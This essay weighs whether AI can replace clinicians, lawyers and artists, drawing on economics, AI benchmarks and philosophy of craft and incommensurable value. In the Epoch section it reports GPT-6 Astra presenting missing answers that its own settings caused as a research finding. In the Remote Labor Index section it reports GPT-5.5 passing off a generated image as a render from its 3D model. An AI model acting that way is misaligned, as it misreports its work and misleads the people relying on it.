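# Whether AI can replace clinicians, lawyers and artists, and what is lost when it does

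## What professionals do and what replacing them would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now draft a contract, suggest a diagnosis or produce an illustration, work that only trained people did until a few years ago. Most current AI assistants are built around a large language model (LLM), a system that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it. Economists, philosophers and professionals disagree about whether AI can replace clinicians, lawyers and artists, and about what would be lost if it did. Some expect AI to take over much professional work. Others answer that mastery of a craft has no easy substitute, partly because mastery and any substitute may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale of value measures both. A third group wants experts to keep their roles and work with AI.

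### What sets a profession apart

In 1963 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked why the market for medical care differs so much from the market for ordinary goods. He observed that a patient cannot try out a treatment before buying it, and that the doctor knows far more about its likely effects. The patient therefore has to trust the doctor, and Arrow argued that societies have built rules and customs around that need. Training is long and costly, and licensing keeps out the untrained. People expect a doctor to recommend what the patient needs, regardless of what the doctor would earn from it, and to certify an injury truthfully even when the patient would prefer another answer. Arrow thought these duties were weaker in practice than in theory. He also pointed out that licensing restricts the supply of doctors and so raises the price of care, which is one reason a cheap substitute appeals to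 people. He saw strong similarities between the markets for medicine and law.

Clients often cannot judge the quality of a professional's work even after it is done. Economists call such services credence goods. In *Credence goods in the literature*, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) put doctors and lawyers in this class, along with car mechanics and taxi drivers, and review experiments on how often sellers exploit buyers' inability to judge. In one experiment, a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended some. Training and a licence evidently do not guarantee good advice. But a patient who cannot judge a dentist's advice cannot judge an AI system's either, so replacing the dentist would not remove the problem that licences and duties were meant to solve.

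Artists don't fit this description well. No state licenses novelists, and a reader can decide for herself whether a novel was worth the time. But writers, painters and composers share craft mastery with doctors and lawyers. This is skill that comes from long practice, including the judgement to see what a particular case needs.

### Tasks, occupations and two ways of using AI

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a scan, and an occupation is the set of tasks that make up a person's job. The US Department of Labor's O*NET database lists 20,000 tasks by occupation, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over*. In the economic framework that *AI and jobs* (2025) reviews, firms give each task to workers or machines. As AI improves, firms give more tasks to machines, which displaces workers, though higher output and new tasks can create work elsewhere.

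A man comes to a hospital with a fever and a cough. The doctor takes his history, examines him, reaches a diagnosis, prescribes an antibiotic, explains how to take it and signs the record. The history, the diagnosis and the explanation consist mostly of language, and an LLM can produce all of it. The examination needs a body to put a stethoscope on his back and press where it hurts. An LLM could write the prescription, but the prescription normally has no force unless a licensed person issues it. Signing the record also requires a licence, even though it takes no skill, because the signature marks who is answerable.

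The visit is harder to divide than the list makes it look. The doctor may hear the man run out of breath mid-sentence while taking his history, which makes the history part of the examination. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that the effect of AI on an occupation depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. Where separation is easy, AI takes the task and the human role narrows. Where it is hard, the job tends to survive whole. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* makes the same argument in plain words. The order of the work also matters. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, summarised in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), production is a sequence of steps, and AI takes over runs of neighbouring ones. In the hospital visit, a physical examination sits between two language tasks, which makes it harder to hand both to AI as a single run.

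The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that such lists capture a job. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he asks whether you could divide your own job into well-defined tasks so that automating each one would automate the whole job. He suspects that most people would say no, and that the idea seems plausible mainly for jobs we understand less well than our own.

Replacement is best defined for a piece of work, not a whole occupation. AI replaces a professional when it does a piece of professional work and no professional does or approves it. It assists when a professional uses it but makes the decision or finishes the work. The same software can do both, as in a Utah pilot where an AI system first assists doctors with prescription renewals and may later replace them in that work. In January 2026 the state announced that the system, from the company Doctronic, could renew prescriptions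 for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company if it kept to a contract with safety and privacy protections, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford research summary. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors must review the first 250 renewal decisions in each class of drug, after which the system may renew drugs in that class by itself.

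The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment plans from the pilot. Even so, the state's medical board wanted it halted by July, according to Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). In October Utah went further and let an AI system issue first prescriptions, for acne. Doctors have to review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026), so the system assists doctors rather than replacing them. Both decisions show that a government can end the protection a licence gives to a task.

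### Knowledge that nobody can state

For decades economists had good reason to think that skilled work was safe from computers, because it relies on tacit knowledge, which is knowing how to do something without being able to state it fully as rules. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966, "We can know more than we can tell." A child who learns to ride a bicycle, for example, could not write down what she has learned. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, give the example of an experienced nurse who notices that a patient is getting worse, often before the monitors show any change. They build on the work of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who held that experts stop relying on explicit rules.

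Conventional computer programs follow instructions written in advance, so programmers could automate only what they could state as rules. The economist David Autor named this limit Polanyi's Paradox. It helps explain why computers took over many clerical and production jobs, which followed explicit procedures. Nobody could write out the procedure for choosing a cancer patient's treatment or composing a persuasive legal brief. Autor (2024) adds in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that professionals gained from computers, because easier access to information left them more time for decisions, and their earnings rose steeply.

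Autor's 2014 paper, *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, discusses a possible way round the limit, in which machines learn from human examples and so infer rules that people apply without understanding them. At the time he considered the obstacles to automating judgement and common sense immense, according to MIT's summary of the paper. By 2024 he was calling AI "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge", though he still expected it mainly to advise the people who make decisions.

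An LLM gets past Polanyi's Paradox because nobody has to tell it the rules. During training, it receives passages from an enormous collection of text and computes how probable each possible next word is. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next word, then slightly adjusts the system's internal numbers so that the right word would have been a little more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. In medical writing, "fever, stiff neck and dislike of bright light" often comes shortly before "meningitis". A system that predicts such text well has absorbed that link, along with many weaker ones that are not spelled out in any textbook.

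In the next stage, graded feedback, the system produces several answers to the same question and a grader scores them. The grader can be a person, a model trained to imitate people's scores, or an automatic check, such as a test of whether software runs. Training then adjusts the system's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage weakens the old argument for the safety of skilled work more than any other stage does. A senior lawyer who could never write down what makes a brief persuasive can still say which of two briefs is better, and the training requires only that judgment from her.

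An LLM that learns from text picks up little of what a surgeon knows by touch, because little of it has been written down. Training also favours answers that the grader scores highly, and a grader can prefer a confident, pleasant answer to one that would help the patient more.

### Meehl's formulas and the MYCIN program

Machines were matching professionals long before LLMs existed, but this changed practice surprisingly little. In 1954 the psychologist and psychotherapist Paul Meehl published a comparison of two ways to make predictions about a person: the clinical method, in which an expert weighs the facts mentally, and the statistical method, in which a formula combines them.

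One study in the book compared two ways of predicting the first-term grades of 162 new university students. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Experienced counsellors had the same two numbers, further test results, an eight-page form about the student and an interview. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the real grades, the equation scored 0.45 for the men and the counsellors scored 0.35. For the women, they scored 0.70 and 0.69. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes the book's overall count of 16 to 20 studies, in all but one of which the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

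Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded that the one exception should have counted as a tie. They also reported on a much larger collection of 136 studies. The formula was clearly better than the clinicians in 64, about equal in 64, and worse in 8. In most of these studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and their experience made little or no difference to the outcome.

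That is strong evidence about one task, predicting an outcome once the facts are in hand. Somebody still had to collect the facts, and in a study of shock therapy for schizophrenia, the winning formula relied partly on psychiatrists' impressions of their patients. Meehl himself believed that clinicians have powers that are almost impossible to duplicate because they are organisms like their clients, but that straight prediction was the wrong place to look for those powers.

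Most professionals kept using their own judgement anyway. In 1986 Meehl gave several reasons, including fear of unemployment, professionals' self-image and the feeling that an equation treats a person as an object. He was dismissive of them all, but the last is harder to dismiss when patients feel that way too.

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, was an expert system, a program that reasons from rules stated by human specialists. It used about 450 rules to identify serious infections and choose drugs against them, a field narrow enough that specialists could put a fair part of what they knew into words. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists rated MYCIN's prescriptions, those of five Stanford specialists and three more junior people, and the treatment each patient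 had actually received, without knowing whether a person or a machine had chosen them. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, against an average of 55.5 per cent for the five specialists and 30 per cent for a medical student. Ten cases are few, and MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of eighty, but it is fair to say that MYCIN was at least as good as the specialists on those cases.

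No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in answers, many of them laboratory results that another Stanford computer already held. A consultation could take half an hour or even an hour, and most doctors were content with their own choice of antibiotic. *Major Lessons from This Work* adds that the computers cost too much for so narrow a tool, and that doctors who have to take responsibility for a treatment will not trust advice that comes without an explanation. MYCIN's builders shelved the infection rules in 1978, and new antibiotics soon made them out of date.

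Current LLMs remove most of these obstacles because they accept ordinary language, answer in seconds and cover all of medicine. The doctor is still responsible for the treatment, as in 1978.

### Four things a professional may supply

MYCIN could supply a good prescription, but doctors and hospitals needed more than that. People may want up to four things from a professional.

The most obvious thing professionals provide is a result, such as the right antibiotic, a contract that holds up in court or a book cover. They also judge what a particular case needs, including when the usual rule does not fit. For Rousse and Scapini, judgement also includes deciding what is worth doing at all, and they doubt that any algorithm can automate it. Professionals also answer for their work. They can vouch for it beforehand, and afterwards the client can blame or sue them, or a regulator can strike them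 off. Finally, it can matter simply that a person did the work. A patient may want to hear bad news from another human being even if a machine would word it better, and a buyer may care that somebody painted a picture even if a copy would look the same on the wall.

People can get some of these without the others. When the software renews a Utah patient's blood-pressure tablets, the patient gets the result, and perhaps that is all anyone wants from a renewal. A widow who asks a lawyer to contest a will is probably looking for the first three, and may not care much about the fourth. The following sections cover whether AI can supply each of the four, and how much it matters to people when it cannot.

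## The case that AI will replace much professional work

Richard Susskind, who began building AI systems for lawyers in the 1980s, and his son Daniel, an economist, made the best-known argument for replacement several years before LLMs reached the public. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), a paper that condenses their 2015 book, starts by arguing that professions exist because nobody can know everything. People have health, legal or money problems they can't solve alone, so they go to someone with the knowledge and experience to solve them. Societies built the professions to look after this expertise and gave doctors and lawyers the exclusive right to provide certain services, an arrangement the Susskinds call a grand bargain.

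On this account, patients want to get well and litigants want their disputes settled, and neither wants a professional for the professional's sake. Professionals were the way to get these results while expertise was held in books and in trained people's heads. If something else can provide the same results better or more cheaply, the reason for relying on professionals disappears.

The Susskinds expect two developments to happen together for some time. Professionals will use technology to do their usual work more efficiently, and machines, or people who are not traditional professionals but have good machines, will take over more of the tasks. In the long run they expect the second development to dominate. They think jobs will lose tasks gradually, and in the medium run they predict that professionals will move to new roles rather than lose work in large numbers. They describe six ways in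 which a society could produce and share expertise, and only one needs no human expert. In another, a nurse uses diagnostic software to do work that used to require a doctor.

Richard and Daniel Susskind's reply to Polanyi's Paradox came out of a mistake Richard had made. In 1988 he helped launch the Latent Damage System, a program that told users whether it was too late to sue under a particular British statute. It was built by asking the leading expert on the statute how he reasoned. Susskind thought then that a machine could match an expert only by copying the expert's reasoning, so nobody could automate the skill of a chess champion who cannot explain his moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by examining up to 330 million moves a second, while a great player looks at perhaps 100 in a turn. The Susskinds now call the old assumption the AI Fallacy.

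The Susskinds think professionals reason wrongly about judgement. A sceptical doctor asks how a machine could ever exercise it, while the Susskinds ask what people want judgement for, and answer that they want help with uncertainty. Evidence can settle whether a machine handles uncertainty better than a person, and the Susskinds think that in many cases it already does.

Comparing a case with past ones works well for a suspicious mole, but less well for a cancer patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one. She may be uncertain about what she wants, and no number of past cases will settle that for her. The Susskinds do accept that there may be moral limits. They ask whether anyone would be comfortable with machines that pass life sentences or decide to turn off life support, and they want a public debate about it.

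### A date for medicine

The Susskinds gave no date for the long run, but a later paper gives one for part of medicine. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, a doctor and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, his colleague Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA). They argue that LLMs already rival or outperform licensed doctors at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the conditions that could explain it, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because the models are improving quickly while doctors who rely on them may lose skill. They conclude that by 2030 AI working alone will probably be ready for "some, maybe many"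 medical workflows, a passage that Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes.

The physician Robert Wachter argues in his book *A Giant Leap* that the best care will come from doctors who use AI, and he predicts that care from AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". The JAMA paper argues that, for the five tasks, AI alone will provide better care than doctors who use it. If so, patients who pay extra to have a doctor check the AI's answer will get worse care.

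Emanuel explained the reasoning in an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026). If AI is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a doctor who reviews its answers is more likely to introduce mistakes than to correct them. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 cases and gets ten wrong. A doctor who catches all ten, but wrongly overrules one correct answer in every hundred, adds about a hundred new mistakes. If a weaker AI gets 2,000 wrong, a doctor who catches only half of them and overrules correct answers at the same rate prevents 1,000 mistakes and adds 80. Supervision helps only while doctors catch more mistakes than they add, and each improvement in the AI leaves fewer to catch. The authors also cite experiments in which people made a stronger AI's answers worse.

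Some mistakes do more harm than others. A doctor who orders a hundred needless blood tests and stops ten fatal prescriptions has done her patients a lot of good. A doctor who steps in only when an answer looks dangerous would probably spoil far fewer than one in a hundred answers. So the conclusion depends on how good the AI gets and on how doctors supervise it, which hospitals can change.

Two of the four authors stand to gain if health systems believe them. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an online primary care company, and his father Vinod, a venture capitalist, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to check which studies the authors chose to count. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?*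 (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, notes that the authors dismiss an analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, on the ground that 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is fair because the field moves so fast. The authors' own evidence is also dated, but that probably helps their case, since newer models have overtaken the ones they cite.

A bigger weakness is that nearly all of the evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. For this reason, the cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim "remains unproven", and Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge the gap. Emanuel blames it partly on the lack of settled rules for when to approve such a system, who is liable for its mistakes and how to pay for it. He says they wrote the article partly to make health systems start on those questions. They also exclude radiology from their claim, because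 AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there.

The AMA has not changed its position. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Most people would not, but chest pain may need immediate hands-on care, and the authors accept that physical procedures keep doctors involved. They are thinking more of visits like a routine appointment about cholesterol.

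### How professional judgement gets into the models

The forecast that AI will replace much professional work assumes that models will keep learning what professionals know. AI developers now pay professionals to speed up this learning, and firms such as Mercor recruit specialists for the developers.

Mercor's benchmark, the AI Productivity Index (APEX), has 100 cases each for medicine, law, finance and consulting, and gives the model source documents such as patient charts. In one medical case, the model must decide from a patient's records whether to change a prescription dose, given that the liver tests are stable. An expert writes a rubric for each case, a scoring guide that lists what a good answer must contain. For the liver case, a rubric might award a point for using the most recent test and another for saying when to repeat it, and deduct one for changing a dose that is working.

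The same kind of rubric that scores a model in a test also supplies the graded feedback in training. Developers try to keep test cases out of training, since a model that has practised on them would earn a meaningless score, but they use the model's failures on the test to decide which new cases to commission. Professionals also write corrections. A lawyer can rewrite a clause that a model has drafted badly, and the developer trains the model on her version.

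People who expect AI to replace professionals put so much weight on this because it changes the economics of expertise. A senior doctor might train a few dozen juniors in her career, but the knowledge she puts into a rubric helps to shape a model that any number of patients can consult at once.

The method works best for skills that a rubric can capture. An expert who writes one has to say what makes an answer good, which brings back part of the difficulty Polanyi described. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found in *Remote Labor Index* that, especially in design work, a piece could meet the items on a rubric and still fall below professional standards. They dropped detailed rubrics and had people judge each piece as a whole. Developers can also train models on overall judgements, but these give a model less information about what to change.

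Mercor's *Will AI replace doctors?* reports that the best model scores 71.6 per cent on APEX's cases for general practitioners. Mercor concludes that AI will assist doctors rather than replace them, but it has a financial interest in that conclusion because it earns money by finding doctors for AI developers.

### The argument from access

Wachter and the JAMA paper both compare AI with a doctor the patient can see, but many people have no such doctor, or lawyer. The Susskinds call the professions unaffordable, since most people have no access to a first-rate professional and some have no access to any. A tenant who receives an eviction notice and cannot pay for legal advice has to choose between an AI's answer and her own guess, so an AI that is clearly worse than a good lawyer could still help her a great deal. Shortages strengthen the argument. Mercor cites a projection by the Association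 of American Medical Colleges that the United States could be short 86,000 doctors by 2036, and Arrow pointed out that licensing restricts the supply.

If this is right, AI-only care would be worth having even if Wachter is correct that it is second best, because many people would otherwise get no care. This is probably the strongest argument for letting AI work without a professional, and it doesn't require AI to outperform professionals.

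The argument for giving AI to people who have no professional assumes that AI is better than no help, which isn't guaranteed. A tenant who knows she doesn't understand the law may look for a free advice service, while one who gets a confident wrong answer may miss the deadline to respond. The argument also applies only to people who have no professional. A health system that used it to justify moving existing patients from doctors to software would be reducing their access to doctors. The Susskinds themselves worry that technology companies could become the new gatekeepers and put up more barriers between people and expertise.

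### Tests across professions

Several groups have tried to measure how much professional work AI can already do, and their headline figures range from about 16 to over 70 per cent.

The results most favourable to AI come from GDPval, a test that OpenAI built. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, chosen from the best-paid, mainly digital jobs in nine sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and each task asks for something like a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one from a model and one from a professional, and ranks them. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model won or tied in about 74 per cent of comparisons.

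Models have improved since. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first among newer models, with an Elo rating of 1866. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, so they rank the models but do not by themselves show how often a model's work matches a professional's.

The Remote Labor Index is a much harder test. Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 whole projects, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields that include architecture, animation, graphic design, audio and data analysis. The projects took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and it succeeds only if evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a "reasonable client".

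When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By the summer of 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of that rise comes from a better set-up. The testers added a second AI that criticises the output until it judges the work acceptable, and raised the spending limit from $30 a project to $150 for Fable 5, a little less than the median freelancer charged. Even so, the success rate rose sixfold in under a year, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

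In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 per cent of the standards Epoch AI sets for its employees. They count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying.

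In November Epoch AI tested six newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and none met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The result is less damning than it sounds. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt and the group had begun to automate it. If tasks are removed from the test once AI can do them, the test will keep showing failure even as AI takes over more of the work.

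### Why the results differ

Models do worse on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects than on GDPval's tasks, which are well specified and end in a single piece of office work. Project length does not seem to explain the gap. Freelance projects can take days, and each extra step is another chance to go wrong, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Current models finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

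The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval consists largely of documents and spreadsheets, close to the text that LLMs learn from. Mazeika and colleagues designed Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* to include less writing and software and more design, video and 3D modelling, where a worker has to operate specialist programs and notice when the result looks wrong. In the early rounds, evaluators judged 45.6 per cent of the failed projects to be of poor quality and 35.7 per cent incomplete.

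Measured success rates also depend on how closely the judge looks. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. Anyone who compared only the pictures might have passed the work. The Center for AI Safety found that an automated judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed about 6 per cent.

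Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 long professional tasks across 55 sub-industries. Its leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4 per cent but passes only 45.9 per cent of the tasks. The score matters more for assistance, since a professional can repair a draft that is three-quarters right, but replacement requires work that nobody needs to repair, so the pass rate is the better guide to it. The pass rate can rise quickly when a model that was nearly good enough improves a little.

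Even a perfect pass rate would leave part of most jobs untested. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI and work, judged that Fable 5.2 was almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but that for most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. The Remote Labor Index excludes any project that requires talking to the client, so every brief in it comes from someone who already knows what to ask for. It doesn't test whether AI could help a couple who ask an architect for "more light" with no idea what that would cost or which wall would have to go.

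## The case that craft mastery cannot be exchanged for a cheap substitute

The Susskinds assume that people want results and care little how they come about. An older line of thought starts from the person doing the work. Several critics and philosophers, and one furniture maker, have argued that skilled work has a value beyond its results, so that a cheaper way of getting the same results still costs something. None of them set out the whole argument, but their writings together supply three premises and a conclusion:

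1. Mastery of a craft brings goods that people can find only by practising the craft.
2. A cheap substitute competes with mastery only on price and surface quality.
3. No common scale of value measures both the goods of mastery and the money saved.
4. So the saving does not make good the loss.

### Goods that only the practice can give

Critics objected to cheap substitutes for craft long before computers. In *The Stones of Venice* (1853) the English critic John Ruskin wrote that the division of labour really divides the labourers, until all the intelligence a man has left goes into making the point of a pin. He agreed that making many pins in a day was good, but he asked buyers to give up any cheapness "to be got only by the degradation of the workman". William Morris, the designer and socialist, wrote a preface to an 1892 reprint of one chapter, *The Nature of Gothic*, and took from it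 the lesson that "art is the expression of man's pleasure in labour". In the same chapter Ruskin objected to having one man always thinking and another always working. An illustrator whose job has become correcting the hands in AI pictures might agree, since she now fixes pictures instead of inventing them.

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the idea a more exact form in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an article taken from his book *After Virtue*. He imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no interest in the game but loves sweets. The child gets 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for winning. As long as sweets are the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. In time, MacIntyre hopes, the child will come to value what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination.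 From then on, a child who cheats defeats only itself. The sweets are an external good of chess, like money and fame for adults, because there is always some other way to get them. The rewards of playing well are internal goods, which people can describe only in terms of chess or a game like it, and can recognise only after having played.

MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, in which people who try to meet those standards extend both their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. Architecture, farming, painting and medicine are practices, but bricklaying and planting turnips are not. These examples suggest that an AI system could take over many single tasks without affecting the practice. Renewing a prescription is more like planting turnips than farming, and medicine would still be a practice if an AI system did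 it.

MacIntyre's main example is portrait painting, in which he finds two internal goods. One is the excellence of the work, which for painters from Giotto to Rembrandt meant learning to show the face that a sitter deserves. The other is the life of a painter. Nobody can live as a painter without painting, so the premise is true of that good almost by definition. It is less secure for the excellence of the work, because people who have never painted can enjoy portraits. MacIntyre accepts this only in part, because he thinks that judging a portrait takes a competence that people get by painting or by learning systematically what painters have to teach. If he is right, most buyers receive only some of what a good portrait offers, and many would not notice if it were missing.

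Medicine and law fit MacIntyre's account less easily. Sinnicks (2017), in *Moral Education at Work*, addresses Paul Hager's objection that productive work is more closely tied to external goods than MacIntyre allows. A chess player who earns nothing is still playing chess, but a doctor works for a patient who takes no part in the practice and mostly wants to get better.

The sociologist Richard Sennett's *The Craftsman* (2008) defines craftsmanship as "the desire to do a job well for its own sake" and finds it in computer programmers and doctors as well as artists. *The Troubled Craftsman*, an extract from the book, describes a conductor who makes the string players repeat a passage until their bows move at the same speed, while the orchestra's manager worries about overtime. The conductor might have a better chance of being rehired if he kept to schedule. Sennett lists pride among the rewards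 of such dedication, but his most useful example concerns understanding. A young architect at MIT said that drawing a site by hand, with its contours and trees, fixed it in her mind in a way that letting a computer regenerate it did not. One architect's remark is thin evidence, but it describes a benefit that could reach the people who use the building, since an architect who knows the slope may put the door in a better place.

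*Missing the point?* (2026), a University of Edinburgh blog post, applies MacIntyre's argument to students who use generative AI uncritically. They may still get the degree, but they don't develop the judgement that studying was supposed to form. The argument fits students better than working lawyers, whose clients don't hire them to develop their own judgement. It is still relevant to lawyers' training. *The AI Expertise Paradox* (2026), a letter in *Issues in Science and Technology*, warns that the tools that help novices perform like experts also make them less likely to become experts.

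### Pye and the workmanship of risk

David Pye, a woodworker who taught furniture design at the Royal College of Art in London, thought Ruskin had left the subject of craftsmanship in a muddle. He wanted a definition that described how people make things, without any claim to moral superiority. *Craft in Modernity* (Meehan, 2022) quotes his 1968 definition of craftsmanship as work "using any kind of technique or apparatus" in which the quality of the result depends on the maker's judgement, dexterity and care, so that it is "continually at risk during the process of making". Pye called this the workmanship of risk. Dentists face this risk as carvers do, because a slip of the tool can ruin the work.

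In the workmanship of certainty, by contrast, the maker has settled the quality of the result before producing anything for sale. Klein, in *The Risk is to the Object Itself*, gives Pye's examples of the two kinds, writing with a pen and printing with a press. Typing falls between them, because a typist can spoil a page in countless ways but can't make an N look like a U.

An AI image generator fits neither description well. The same request can produce a fine portrait or one with a misshapen ear, so the result isn't certain in advance, but its quality doesn't depend on anyone's care during the making. Another of Pye's distinctions fits better. The design magazine Eye (2017) quotes his view that design is what words and drawings can convey, and workmanship is what they cannot. A person who types a description of a portrait supplies a design, and the software supplies something like workmanship,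 which it has derived from pictures that other people made.

A substitute can compete on more than price and surface quality. Pye thought factories could produce excellent things, but he wanted to keep the workmanship of risk because it gives the world a variety that regulated production lacks. An image generator can make a different portrait for every sitter, so it competes on variety too. Substitutes can also compete on substance, as MYCIN did when it chose drugs at least as well as the specialists.

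A narrower version of the premise holds. Some substitutes look right but aren't, like the attractive bathroom picture that hid a crude 3D model, and a buyer who can't see the difference will treat them as equal to the real thing. How often this happens varies by field, and in art, blind comparisons can test part of it.

Pye also valued the product over the process of making. In a 1976 interview, reprinted in This Public Address' *David Pye*, Marigold Coleman asked whether the making mattered more to him than the objects. He was appalled, and answered, "The result is what matters." He granted, too, that the workmanship of risk is in many contexts "an utter waste of time" (quoted in Meehan). So Pye supports skilled handwork where it makes better things, but not for the sake of the maker's inner life. That part of the case rests on MacIntyre, Sennett and Morris.

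### A portrait, £500 and another £10

The premise that no common scale measures mastery and money can mean that they share no unit, or that neither can be ranked against the other. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, writes that philosophers have used the word "incommensurable" for a jumble of loosely related ideas. The original case comes from geometry, according to the 2007 version of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on the subject. The ancient Greeks found that no unit, however small, goes exactly into both the side of a square and its diagonal. Yet the diagonal is clearly longer, so two things can be ranked without sharing a unit.

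The philosopher Joseph Raz used a stronger definition, in which two things are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. His example is a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. His test is now called the small-improvement argument, and the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains it step by step.

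Suppose a woman wants a portrait of her father, and can either have one by a painter or have an AI portrait and keep £500. After a week's thought, she finds neither option better. If the two were equal in value, money could measure both, and any extra money added to one would make it the better option, just as an extra penny would settle a choice between a £20 note and two £10 notes. Suppose the AI option then included another £10. The AI portrait with £510 is plainly better than the same portrait with £500, but she is no readier to give up the painting than before. So the painting is neither better than, worse than, nor equal in value to the AI portrait with £500.

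If the AI portrait saved her £5, she would take the painting, and if it saved her £50,000, she would probably take the AI portrait. The test therefore shows that money doesn't settle her choice within some range of savings between those sums. It doesn't show that a painting is beyond price.

Philosophers also disagree about how to explain the range. The buyer may not know her own mind, and a better-informed buyer would see that one option was better. John Broome and others blame vagueness. Just as it can be neither true nor false that a man is bald, there may be sums for which it is neither true nor false that the painting is better. Ruth Chang argues that besides being better, worse or equal, two things can be "on a par". She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is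 comparable with that last sculptor. One small step up the line should not make comparison impossible, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too, even though neither is more creative and their creativity is too different to be equal.

Raz's argument about marriage goes further than his test. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their husband or wife for a month, and Raz thinks this indignation is part of what it takes to have such a marriage. He doesn't claim that companionship is worth more than money or that taking the money is against reason, only that a person who takes it has become unfit for a certain kind of relationship. The same may be true of mastery. A painter who let a company put her signature on AI pictures for a fee would have done something stranger than setting a price on her work. Chang objects that Raz makes incommensurability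 depend on social convention. The objection has some force for craft, because conventions about work do change, and few people now think less of a neighbour for buying a factory-made chair.

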